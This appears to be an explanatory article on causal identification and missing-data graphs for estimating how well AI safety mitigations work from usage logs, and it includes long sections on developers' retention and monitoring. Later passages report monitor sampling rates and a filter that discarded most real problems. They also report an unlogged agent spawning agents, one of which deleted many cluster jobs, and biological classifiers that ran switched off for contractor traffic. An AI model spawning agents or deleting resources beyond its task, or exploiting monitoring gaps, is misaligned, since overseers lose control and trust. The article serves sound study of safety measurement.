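If an analyst finds no derivation, the effect may not be identified, or the analyst may have missed a step. In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules could derive every identified effect. In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl (*Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*) and Huang and Valtorta (*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*) independently proved that the rules can.

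This property is called completeness. If an effect is identified, it can be reduced to a formula without do-operators in a finite number of steps, using only the rules and ordinary probability algebra. If no such reduction exists, there are rival models like those in the table, and telling them apart requires further assumptions or data. Huang and Valtorta also showed that rule 1 is redundant, because an analyst can get the same result by using rule 2 to turn an observation into an action and rule 3 to drop the action.

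The theorem gives no hint about which rule to apply when. The ID algorithm (short for identification) takes over that work: given a graph and an effect, it returns either a formula or a failure. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, describes a version that is simple enough to follow by hand on small graphs:

1. Replace each hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow between the variables it affects.
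2. Keep Y and every variable that has a path of arrows to Y that avoids A.
3. Sort these variables into groups, putting together those that double-headed arrows connect. The effect is a product with one factor per group, summed over every variable except Y. A group's factor is its distribution when someone sets all the other variables.
4. Work out each factor by setting the other variables one at a time and erasing the arrows into each. A variable is available for setting only if no other variable is both downstream of it and connected to it through double-headed arrows. If variables remain and none is available, report failure.

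The front-door graph becomes A → M → Y with A ↔ Y, and M and Y form separate groups. For Y's factor, the algorithm has to set A and M. It can't set A first, because Y is downstream of A and a double-headed arrow joins them. It can set M first, which erases A → M. Y is then no longer downstream of A, so the algorithm can set A. In the bow graph, A is the only variable to set. It can't be set for the same reason, and there is no M to set first, so the algorithm reports failure.

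Setting a variable only erases arrows, so it can't make another variable unavailable, and the algorithm never has to go back and try a different order. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) shows that the seven-line version from 2006 decides every case in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. R and Python packages implement the algorithm. The formulas can be unwieldy in larger graphs, where ratios of sums appear inside further sums.

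Shpitser's paper also corrects an earlier published corollary, which stated that an effect is identified only if the graph contains no obstructive structure, called a hedge, for any subset of the actions and outcomes. The corollary was wrong, but the algorithm itself was correct. In his counterexample, the effect of setting two variables together is identified, although the effect of setting one of them alone is not. A developer with two overlapping mitigations might therefore be able to learn from the log what both do together, but not what one does alone.

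Completeness also depends on the analyst having all the recorded variables in one table, but a developer may have several tables that privacy rules forbid it to link. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources*, wrote a program that searches for ways to derive a causal effect from any collection of such tables. In one example, a company wants to know how performance affects salary and has personnel records and an anonymous survey of attitudes. The program finds a formula that combines the two.

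But *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that the rules are not complete for arbitrary collections of tables. In its counterexample, the graph is W ← X ← U → Z → T with U hidden, and the analyst has three tables, one each for X and Z, X and T, and Z and W. Together these determine the joint distribution of W and T, which the analyst can calculate by solving a system of linear equations but cannot derive by any sequence of the rules. So when a search finds no formula from unlinked tables, the effect may still be identified.

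### Unrecorded intent

Frauen and colleagues argue that many decisions in building language models, from choosing training data to designing a router, are causal questions because each depends on how the system would behave under another choice. In their router example, the target is the average result if every query had gone to one particular model, but the log contains each query's result only for the model the router picked. Back-door adjustment recovers the target if the recorded context includes every common cause of the routing and the result. They list whether the prompt and the logged context are enough as an open question.

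For an automatic mitigation, there is a good argument that adjusting for logged variables can remove confounding by a user's hidden intent. Intent can affect a router's decision only through the router's inputs. If the log stores all of those inputs, adjusting for them blocks every path from intent to A. Intent then doesn't bias the estimate, however strongly it affects the response.

The log has to store every input that determined whether the mitigation was on. For example, OpenAI's safety summaries draw on earlier chats, so an analyst with only the text of the current chat would miss part of the reason. Human decisions are even harder to capture, because the log may not show why someone picks a model by hand or turns off automatic switching, or why an employee escalates a case after reading it.

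Even complete inputs are hard to adjust for, because conversations are long and hardly any two are the same. The analyst can't sort them into a small table like the one for high and low risk. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning, in which one model predicts the outcome from the context and another predicts whether the mitigation is on. The analyst then estimates the effect from the part of each that the models failed to predict. This limits the bias from errors in the two models, but it can't correct for a confounder that is missing from the log.

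Routing message by message adds another complication. The user's second message, L, affects whether the router acts again (A₂), but it is also a reaction to what happened after the first message (A₁). L is a confounder for the second decision and a mediator for the first, so neither leaving it out nor simply holding it fixed is right. If there are no other common causes, the correct formula, which Shpitser gives as an example, is

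P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_l P(y | l, a₁, a₂) P(l | a₁)

It weights each possible second message by how often it follows the chosen first action.

### Overlap and fixed thresholds

All these formulas require overlap. The definition of identification in Pearl's paper assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, so the ID algorithm can return a formula that can't be computed from the log. Suppose the router sent all 10,000 high-risk conversations to the careful model. The log would then contain no harm rate for high-risk conversations without the mitigation. With the mitigation off for everyone, the overall harm rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × q, where q is the missing rate. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, and the rate with the mitigation on is 1.45%, so we couldn't tell from the log whether the mitigation helps.

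Weak overlap causes a milder version of the problem. If the router missed 1% of high-risk conversations, the logs would contain 100 high-risk conversations without the mitigation, about 20 of them harmful. The 95% confidence interval for q would run from roughly 12% to 28%, so the estimate of total harm without the mitigation would range from 2.1% to 3.7%. Frauen and colleagues list weak overlap as an open problem for systems that choose between texts or prompts, because most candidate texts appear in the log in only a narrow range of contexts.

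Automatic mitigations are especially prone to this. Storing every input a router uses removes the confounding, but if the router follows a fixed rule, those inputs completely determine A. For example, if a classifier triggers the mitigation whenever a risk score S reaches 0.8, every conversation with a score of 0.9 has the mitigation and none with a score of 0.7 does. We need to adjust for the score but can't, because no score occurs with both values of A.

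What remains is a comparison at the threshold, which statisticians call regression discontinuity. Conversations that score 0.799 and 0.801 should be nearly alike except that the classifier fires on the second. The estimate is

P(Y=1 | S just above 0.8) − P(Y=1 | S just below 0.8)

If harm rises smoothly with the score to 6% just below the threshold and then drops to 3% just above it, the mitigation reduces harm by three percentage points for conversations at that score. The analyst must assume that harm would have continued smoothly past 0.8 without the classifier. That assumption fails if another safeguard starts at the same score, or if people with harmful aims reword their requests until they score just below 0.8.

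The method also needs many conversations in a narrow band. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 750 graded conversations on each side, and more after allowing for the slope. Detecting a fall from 0.06% to 0.03% would take nearly 80,000 on each side. Widening the band adds conversations but makes the two sides less alike.

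An estimate at 0.8 is useful to a developer who is considering moving the threshold to 0.78, but much less useful for judging the classifier as a whole. The most dangerous requests probably score close to 1, where the classifier acted on every logged conversation.

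## Putting the causes of missing data into the graph

The formulas that adjust for confounding assume complete records. When some conversations have no harm label, back-door adjustment needs harm rates that the log doesn't directly contain. An m-graph, short for missingness graph, is a causal graph that also shows why values are missing. An analyst can use it to work out whether the incomplete log still determines the effect and, if so, by what formula.

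### Proxies, indicators and three small graphs

In the m-graphs of Mohan and Pearl, each partly observed variable comes with two extra nodes. For the harm label, Y is the true outcome, whether or not anyone labelled the response. One extra node is the missingness indicator R_Y, which is 1 when the label is missing. (Many papers use the opposite coding.) The other is the proxy Y*, the entry in the log:

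Y* = Y if R_Y = 0
Y* = "missing" if R_Y = 1

The analyst sees the proxy Y* and R_Y, but sees Y only through them. Graphs usually leave out Y* because Y and R_Y completely determine it. The arrows into R_Y represent the reasons labels go missing.

If the log always contains the risk level X and the mitigation setting A, the class of missing data depends on what the analyst adds to the example's graph:

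| Class | Arrow into R_Y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | None | A storage fault wipes labels at random |
| MAR | X → R_Y | Graders skip more of the high-risk chats |
| MNAR | Y → R_Y | Users delete chats because the response was harmful |

With more variables, the data are MCAR if nothing connects the indicators to the other variables. They are MAR if no arrow runs from a partly observed variable to an indicator and no indicator shares a hidden cause with any variable. Otherwise they are MNAR.

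Effects can sometimes be estimated even when data are MNAR. Suppose outages wipe some risk scores at random, and graders skip more of the high-risk chats. The data are then MNAR, because the risk score, X, is itself partly missing and affects whether the label is missing. But the chats that have both a score and a label still give the right harm rate for each risk level, and the remaining scores give the right share of high-risk chats. Back-door adjustment needs only these two quantities. Mohan and Pearl doubt that the three classes help someone much once they have drawn the graph.

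### Recovering a distribution in three steps

A quantity is recoverable under the assumed m-graph if some procedure estimates it consistently, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. The procedure has to work for every distribution the graph allows in which every combination of values has some chance of appearing in the log. In practice, the analyst tries to rewrite the quantity using only fully observed variables, proxies and indicators.

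Mohan and Pearl do this in three steps. If labels are missing because of the risk level (X → R_Y), the steps for the joint distribution of X, A and Y are:

1. Split the distribution into factors: P(x, a, y) = P(y | x, a) P(x, a).
2. Add the condition that the label is present. X and A d-separate Y from R_Y, so P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, a, R_Y=0).
3. Replace the variable with its proxy, which is equal to it when R_Y=0: P(x, a, y) = P(y* | x, a, R_Y=0) P(x, a).

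The log contains everything on the right-hand side. Chats without labels still help to estimate P(x, a), so the analyst shouldn't throw them away.

The same idea gives a general sufficient condition for recovery. The analyst has to write the quantity as a product of conditional probabilities, or a sum of such products. In each factor, the variable before the bar must be independent of the missingness indicators of all the variables in that factor, given the variables after the bar. Each partly observed variable then appears only in terms conditional on its being present.

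To estimate a causal effect, the analyst first uses do-calculus to find a formula that would give the effect from complete data, then tries to recover that formula from the incomplete logs. This is impossible if the effect could not be identified even with complete records.

### When high-risk chats are less likely to have labels

Suppose labels are missing for 10% of the low-risk chats and 50% of the high-risk ones, regardless of the mitigation or the response.

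| | All chats | Labelled chats | Harmful, mitigation on | Harmful, mitigation off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 90,000 (90%) | 81,000 (94.2%) | 0.5% | 1% |
| High-risk | 10,000 (10%) | 5,000 (5.8%) | 10% | 20% |

The harm rates within each risk level are still right, apart from chance. But a complete-case analysis drops the unlabelled chats and then weights the rates by the shares among labelled chats:

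mitigation on: 0.942 × 0.5% + 0.058 × 10% = 1.05%
mitigation off: 0.942 × 1% + 0.058 × 20% = 2.10%

Both figures are too low, because high-risk chats make up too little of the labelled sample. The three steps lead to a different formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(y* | x, a, R_Y=0) P(x)

Here the harm rates come from labelled chats and the weights from all logged chats. This gives the correct figures of 1.45% with the mitigation and 2.9% without it. The complete-case analysis finds a reduction of 1.05 percentage points, when the true reduction is 1.45. It correctly finds that the mitigation halves harm, but only because the mitigation halves it at both risk levels.

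Weighting by all logged chats is not always right, however. Suppose the router relies on an automatic risk score S, and heavy server load both makes the score less accurate and causes labels to go missing. The user's intent affects the score and the response. A high score is then better evidence of harmful intent in a labelled chat than in an unlabelled one, because labelled chats come more often from quiet hours. The harm rate at a given score therefore differs between the two groups, and P(y | a, s) is not recoverable. But the effect is:

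P(y | do(a)) = Σ_s P(y* | a, s, R_Y=0) P(s | R_Y=0)

Both the rates and the weights now come from labelled chats only. This works because server load is unrelated to users' intent, so the labelled chats come from a representative sample of users. Mohan and Pearl derive the formula for a medical study in which the quality of a hospital's equipment affects both its X-ray reports and whether patients drop out. In their example, recovery is possible even though one factor of the usual adjustment formula fails their general condition, so that condition is not necessary.

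### When users delete harmful chats

The worst obstacle is a variable that causes its own missingness. Suppose users delete half of the harmful chats when the mitigation is off and none when it is on. The log keeps a deleted chat's risk level and mitigation setting but not its text, so graders can't label it.

Among labelled chats with the mitigation off, the harm rate at high risk falls to 11.1%, as in the earlier deletion example, and at low risk it falls from 1% to 0.50%. Weighting the risk levels by their share of all logged chats gives a harm rate of 1.56% with the mitigation off and 1.45% with it on. The estimate therefore shows almost no effect, although the mitigation still halves harm.

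A larger log would not help. Imagine a second world in which the mitigation barely works, and users delete 0.5% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk chats whatever the response, again only with the mitigation off. The two worlds leave the same log:

| Chats with the mitigation off | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 405 | 200 |
| Labelled harmless | 80,190 | 1,600 |
| Deleted | 405 | 200 |
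| True harm rate if users deleted half of the harmful chats | 1% | 20% |
| True harm rate if the response made no difference to deletion | 0.50% | 11.1% |

With the mitigation off for everyone, the overall harm rate is 2.9% in the first world and 1.56% in the second. The analyst can bound the effect, but the log contains no evidence for one world over the other. Mohan and Pearl conclude that without a model of why values are missing, no algorithm can determine from the data whether a quantity is recoverable.

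They also prove that an m-graph alone can't guarantee recovery of a variable's distribution if the variable has an arrow to its own indicator, shares a hidden cause with it, or is joined to it by a path on which every variable in between is a collider that the analyst holds fixed.

Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects Under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, examined ten m-graphs typical of epidemiological studies, assuming that the missingness indicators have no hidden common causes. The average effect is recoverable in the three graphs where no variable causes its own missingness, but not in the five where both the treatment and a confounder do. For the two graphs where only the outcome causes its own missingness, they conjecture that the effect is not recoverable but have no proof. In the deletion example, the two worlds prove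 that the effect is not recoverable, provided that the graph allows the risk level, the mitigation and the outcome all to affect deletion.

Self-caused missingness doesn't prevent an effect from being recovered if the formula for that effect doesn't use the variable with missing values. Mohan and Pearl describe a study of two successive treatments in which side effects cause patients to drop out and also influence whether the side effects themselves are recorded. The effect of the treatments is still recoverable because the formula uses patients' earlier outcomes and not their side effects.

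### Using the risk level to work out what users deleted

The analyst can sometimes recover the effect even when the outcome causes its own missingness. In the deletion example, this requires the extra assumption that the risk level affects deletion only through the response, so the graph has no arrow X → R_Y.

With the mitigation off, users then delete the same fraction of harmful chats at both risk levels, and likewise for harmless chats. Let h be the number by which the analyst must multiply the labelled harmful chats to get the true total, and let g be the same number for harmless chats. The log contains the total number of chats at each risk level, so

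405h + 80,190g = 81,000
200h + 1,600g = 2,000

The only solution is h = 2 and g = 1, which means users deleted half of the harmful chats and none of the harmless ones. The harm rates are therefore 1% and 20%, and the overall rate with the mitigation off is 2.9%.

Mohan and Pearl introduce this method with a survey in which people's income affects whether they report it, but everyone's work experience is on record. The graph alone can't guarantee recovery, because the method also requires the fully observed variable to be related to the missing one. If harm were equally common at both risk levels, one equation would be a multiple of the other, and they would have many solutions.

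The method also depends heavily on the assumption behind the missing arrow. That assumption is false in the world where the response makes no difference to deletion, because users there delete a larger share of high-risk chats. The equations would still give 2.9%, although the true rate is 1.56%, and the analyst would report a large effect for a mitigation that barely works.

### Searching for a formula

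Finding a formula by hand is harder with missing data, because there are more variables and more ways to rearrange them. Do-search, the program that Tikka and colleagues wrote for combining several tables, can also handle m-graphs. It starts from the distributions the analyst has and repeatedly applies the rules of do-calculus and probability until it reaches the target or can't derive any new distributions. For missing data, it has additional rules that set an indicator to "present" and then replace the proxy with the true variable.

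When labels are missing because of the risk level, one possible derivation is:

1. Start with P(x, a, y*, r_Y), which the log contains, and condition on the other variables to get P(y* | x, a, r_Y).
2. Set R_Y to 0 and replace y* with y, which gives P(y | x, a, R_Y=0).
3. Drop R_Y=0, because X and A d-separate Y from R_Y.
4. Turn a into do(a) and average over P(x), as in ordinary back-door adjustment.

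Tikka and colleagues prove that do-search is sound, so any formula it returns is correct if the graph is. But it is not complete for missing data, so the effect may be recoverable even when do-search finds no formula. It can also be slow, because in the worst case the number of distributions it must consider grows about fourfold with each node, and every partly observed variable adds two nodes, an indicator and a proxy.

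To see how often recovery is possible, Tikka and colleagues ran the program on 6,144 m-graphs with two partly observed variables, X and Y. It never recovered the joint distribution from a graph with more than five arrows, counting a hidden common cause as one arrow. In one graph, it found the effect of X on Y without recovering the distribution of either variable. An analyst should therefore query the program for the effect itself, even if it cannot recover the joint distribution.

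Do-search can also use information from outside the log. In a case-control study, researchers select people according to whether they have a disease, so the outcome affects whether its own value is recorded. If the researchers know how common the disease is in the population, do-search finds a formula for the effect of a risk factor. As with the deletion equations, the formula requires that the risk factor does not directly affect who is included.

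### Which graphs allow recovery

Much of the work towards a complete method starts from an identity. Let V stand for all the variables in a record:

P(V) = P(V, nothing missing) / P(nothing missing | V)

The log contains the numerator, but the denominator is harder to obtain. It is the probability that a record is complete given its true values, some of which may be missing. If the analyst can work out this probability, they can weight each complete record by its inverse. This requires every kind of record to have some chance of being complete, which is the missing-data counterpart of overlap.

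*Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Bhattacharya, Nabi and colleagues, 2019) treats making a value present as an action, much as the ID algorithm treats setting a variable. However, working out the probability for one missingness indicator may require using only records in which another value is present, and this selection can interfere with the next step. The paper's algorithm therefore handles some indicators in parallel, sets others as a group, and treats some variables as hidden at some steps. It succeeds on graphs where earlier methods failed.

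It still misses some cases. Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser (2020), in *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, describe a study of smoking, tar in the lungs and bronchitis in which the algorithm fails although the distribution is recoverable. They then give a complete answer for the full law, which is the joint distribution of the variables and their missingness indicators. In a graph without hidden variables, and provided that every kind of record can be complete, the full law is identified if and only if the graph contains neither of two structures:

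- a variable with an arrow to its own indicator (Y → R_Y)
- a colluder, in which a variable and its indicator both have arrows to another variable's indicator (X → R_Y ← R_X)

If there are hidden common causes, the condition is that no path joins a variable to its own indicator with only colliders in between.

Colluders could easily arise in usage logs. Suppose graders choose which chats to label partly by risk score, and label chats without a score at some other rate. An analyst then cannot learn from the log how the true risk level relates to labelling among chats without a score, so the full law is not identified. But estimating a mitigation's effect requires only the target law (the joint distribution of the variables themselves) or part of it. If scores go missing at random, the target law is still recoverable, by the same argument as for the outages that wipe risk scores.

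If harmful responses also make the score more likely to go missing, the graph gains an arrow (Y → R_X) and the target law is not identified. Any attempt to work out how harm affects whether a score is missing requires the analyst to restrict the data to chats that have scores. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Guo and Nabi, 2026) uses this structure as an example of unavoidable selection bias.

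Karvanen and Tikka (2024) note in *Multiple Imputation Guided by Full Law and Target Law Identifiability* that nobody has yet found a condition that determines in every case whether the target law can be recovered. Guo and Nabi's algorithm builds a tree of possible actions on the indicators and tracks the selection bias that each one causes. If the algorithm can't recover the whole target law, the tree still shows which parts of the missingness process are identified, and these may be enough for the quantity the analyst wants.

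### When a missing value changes what happens next

Ordinary m-graphs have no arrows from a missingness indicator to the variables themselves. This makes sense for a label that a grader adds later, because its absence can't change a conversation that has already ended. But if the risk score is missing when a message arrives, the router has to run without it and may leave the mitigation off, so the graph needs the arrow R_X → A.

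*Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts* (de Aguas, Henckel and colleagues, 2025) extends m-graphs to such cases. Its example is the effect of ADHD medication on Norwegian children's test results. Some children had no score from an earlier test, so parents and clinicians may have decided about medication differently. Missing the earlier test may also have directly affected later results, since those children had less practice. In the extended graph, a label on an arrow indicates that the arrow is active only when the value is present.

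This gives two versions of the average effect. The full average treatment effect is the effect in a hypothetical world where no value was ever missing, and the natural average treatment effect is the effect in the actual system, with its missing values. De Aguas and colleagues estimated that medication had a small effect on test results, and that effect shifted slightly because earlier scores were missing.

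The full and natural effects could differ more for a mitigation. Suppose the careful model also uses the risk score to decide how to respond, and random outages remove the score from 20% of chats. If the mitigation reduces harm by 1.45 percentage points when the score is present and by 0.5 points when it is missing, the full effect is 1.45 points and the natural effect is 0.8 × 1.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.26 points. The natural effect is the mitigation's benefit with the outages, and the full effect is the benefit it could have if the developer fixed them.

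## Why records are missing from AI usage logs

To draw the arrows into a missingness indicator, an analyst needs to know who or what removed the records. Developers disclose much of this when they publish how long they keep conversations and which ones they use. The gaps are often larger than in the examples so far, where the log still recorded a deleted chat's risk level and mitigation setting. Many real conversations leave nothing an analyst is allowed to use. R=1 then means that the whole conversation is missing, and the log no longer gives the true share of high-risk chats.

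### What OpenAI leaves out

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT traffic to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They caution that their rates best describe this "filtered slice" of traffic.

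| Excluded conversations | Arrow into R | Why similar recorded chats may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't share data | Privacy preference → R | These users may have different habits |
| Temporary Chats | Intended topic → R | People may write more frankly |
| Employees, Enterprise, API, Codex | Account or product → R | Users, tools and instructions differ |
| Chats with attachments | Attachment → R | The model also responds to the file |

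If people choose their settings before they start a conversation, none of these arrows comes from the response. The analyst can then still estimate the mitigation's effect in the recorded conversations, if the log contains everything the router used. To extend that estimate to all traffic, the analyst must assume that excluded conversations have the same harm rates as recorded ones with the same risk level and mitigation setting. The analyst also needs the number of excluded conversations at each risk level.

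The second requirement can matter a lot. In the invented log of 100,000 chats, suppose people use temporary chats for 10% of low-risk conversations and 60% of high-risk ones. The log then contains 81,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk chats. The mitigation reduces harm by 0.95 percentage points among these logged chats, compared with a true reduction of 1.45 points across all chats. Switching it on everywhere would prevent 1,450 harmful responses, 645 of them in the 15% of chats missing from the log.

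A developer could correct for this without storing any text. A classifier can score each chat as it happens and keep a running count of chats at each risk level, which the analyst can use as weights.

Users can also change their privacy settings because of a response. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user of its consumer products turns off the model-improvement setting, Anthropic stops using both their earlier and new chats for future training. If an analyst may use only chats covered by such a permission, a user who turns the setting off after one alarming answer removes their whole history from the analysis. The graph then has an arrow Y → R, and the effect can no longer be recovered without further assumptions.

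### Customers whose data the developer never keeps

Some business customers arrange for zero data retention. Under this arrangement, OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the responses once it has processed a request (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

Here the arrow into R comes from the type of contract. The developer has every customer's contract on file, so these data can be MAR. Even so, the effect for these customers is not recoverable, because none of their conversations can appear in the log. The analyst could use harm rates from other customers, but the two groups probably differ. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention.

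A mitigation can be on in conversations that never reach the log. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets special terms for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and responses for at least 30 days, but it temporarily lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention. Its real-time classifiers still run for those customers.

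Because retention terms depend on the model, a new model can change which customers appear in the log, which adds an arrow A → R to the causal graph. Suppose a customer had zero retention on an older model and accepts 30 days of retention to get a safer one. That customer's conversations enter the log only after the switch. If such customers ask riskier questions than others, the new model will look worse than it is.

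Some newer arrangements preserve the data but keep it from the developer. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated systems search the data for misuse and send flags to the customer, whose staff decide whether each one is a false alarm. Anthropic does not necessarily learn their decisions. Customers could still use those decisions as labels to count harmful and harmless responses at each risk level, with and without the mitigation, and share only the totals.

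OpenAI's Private Safety Processing would give the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the content of conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An analyst could count those signals but could not check them or regrade the conversations by another standard.

OpenAI's earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers checked each interaction separately, but some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. If someone splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests, each response may be harmless by itself. Labels on individual responses would then miss the harm, and nobody can reconstruct the sequence once the text is gone.

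### Fixed deletion dates

AI providers delete most business logs after a set period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit for ordinary API traffic, and OpenAI has a similar default for the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API. Both companies can keep some material for longer.

| Traffic | Ordinary text | Text that safety systems flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting it; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows | Up to 2 years |
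| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | None | Possible for specific customers, after notice |

Deleting records by age alone is fairly harmless. If the mitigation was on in some chats and off in comparable ones throughout the past month, that month's log can still be used to estimate the effect for that month. A before-and-after comparison is more easily ruined. If logs are deleted after 30 days, an analyst who starts 31 days after a release has no conversations from before it. The developer can avoid this by grading a random sample of conversations every week and keeping the labels.

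Once a chat's text is deleted, nobody can grade it again with a better grader. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, so for as long as five years a score may exist without the text needed to check it.

When flagged chats are kept longer than others, the missing records are disproportionately unflagged ones. After 30 days, most of the remaining API conversations are ones that a classifier flagged. If the classifier reads responses as well as requests, harm affects which records survive (Y → flag → R). If A=1 means that this same classifier fired, nearly every old record has A=1, and the analyst has almost no A=0 records to compare them with. The effect can be recovered from records up to 30 days old but not from older ones.

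### Labels for flagged chats only

Even when the logs include the text, staff rarely have time to read chats that software hasn't flagged. Those chats therefore usually lack a human label, and R_Y indicates whether the label is missing.

Suppose there are 10,000 high-risk chats with the mitigation off and 10,000 with it on. Software flags 90% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones, and staff read every flagged chat.

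| | Mitigation off | Mitigation on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 1,800 | 900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 400 | 450 |
| Harm rate among flagged chats | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| Harmful but not flagged | 200 | 100 |

The mitigation halves harm, but the harm rate among the chats that staff read falls by less than a fifth. This error arises because harm affects whether a response is flagged, and flagging affects whether staff read it (Y → flag → R_Y). Dividing the number of flagged harmful responses by all 10,000 chats gives 18% without the mitigation and 9% with it. This correctly shows a halving, but only because the software catches the same share of harmful responses in both settings, which cannot be confirmed from the labels alone.

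Reading a random tenth of the unflagged chats would make the effect recoverable. Staff would expect to find about 20 harmful responses with the mitigation off and 10 with it on. Multiplying each count by ten and adding the flagged harmful responses would estimate the true totals. OpenAI's terms for one form of API retention already provide for keeping flagged content and a sample of requests, although for automated review.

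Anthropic samples its own staff's use of its models at several different rates. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor samples 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other API traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. When the rate is known, the analyst can count each sampled record 4 times in the first group and 500 times in the second. No weight is reliable for the last group, because the 0.02% rate was not applied consistently.

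A low sampling rate also makes rare events easy to miss. If ten serious incidents occur in traffic sampled at 0.2%, the sample has about a 2% chance of containing any of them. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at that rate.

After sampling, a second filter screens agent sessions before staff read about 50 of them a week. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Staff label only the sessions that reach them, so their labels cannot show how much harm the filter missed.

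Sometimes an AI session becomes known only because it did damage. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster. The agent started other agents, and people found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Harmless sessions of the same kind attracted no attention, so the known sessions can't be used to estimate how often such sessions cause harm.

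### Answers that never existed

Deleted chats and blocked requests may leave the same blank in a log, but they need different treatment. A deleted chat once contained a response that nobody can read any more. When a classifier blocks a request, the main model never produces the response it would otherwise have given.

Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests would lead to 200 harmful answers without a classifier. The classifier blocks 600 of the requests, and 40 of the remaining 400 receive a harmful answer. Blocked requests produce no harmful answers, so the harm rate with the classifier on is 4%. An analyst who drops the blocked requests gets 10%. An analyst who treats the outcomes of the blocked requests as missing, and fills them in at the rate found among the answered requests, also gets 10%. Both underestimate how much harm the classifier prevents.

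If another model answers the blocked request, as with Fable 5, the outcome is whether that model's answer is harmful. The answer the main model would have given is relevant to the other term in the comparison, P(Y=1 | do(A=0)). Estimating this probability requires similar requests that the classifier let through, or a way to run the main model on the blocked ones.

People who leave the service after a block create more blanks of this kind. In the causal graph, the arrow runs from A to whether a later conversation takes place. These departures also change the mix of low-risk and high-risk chats, so the harm rate can be misleading. If false alarms drove away half of the low-risk users and the mitigation were then turned off again, the next month's harm rate would be 4.5% instead of 2.9%, even though harmful responses would fall from 2,900 to 2,450.

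Imputing chats for users who left would invent conversations that nobody had. It is safer to measure the number of harmful responses per person who was using the service when the mitigation began, which is zero for anyone who left immediately. The mitigation's effect on this number is recoverable if the log links chats to accounts and contains the confounders, but the number covers only harm on that developer's service.

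### Anthropic's missing classifier flags

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in both a mitigation and its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the system kept no record of which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged.

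In a causal graph, this internal-use setting has one arrow to A and another to R_F, the missingness indicator for the classifier's flags. On these platforms, the mitigation was absent and the flags were missing in every exchange. Multiple imputation would have had to estimate the missing flags from other traffic, where blocking was on. Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job was to send dangerous requests, so ordinary users' flags would have been a poor guide to theirs. The log contained nothing that could have corrected for the difference.

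However, Anthropic could still measure the missing value, because a classifier's flag depends on the text and the company still had the transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every user message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

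Measuring again requires no assumption about why the original values are missing, so it is better than imputation when the raw data still exist. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, the missing values from about ten of the eleven months could not have been measured again.

The new measurements also have errors. A prompted Sonnet 5 may flag different messages from the classifiers that should have been running, and reading flagged transcripts does not show what it missed. Checking unflagged exchanges would help, but ruling out rare misuse takes a very large sample. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges at random and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 133,000 exchanges.

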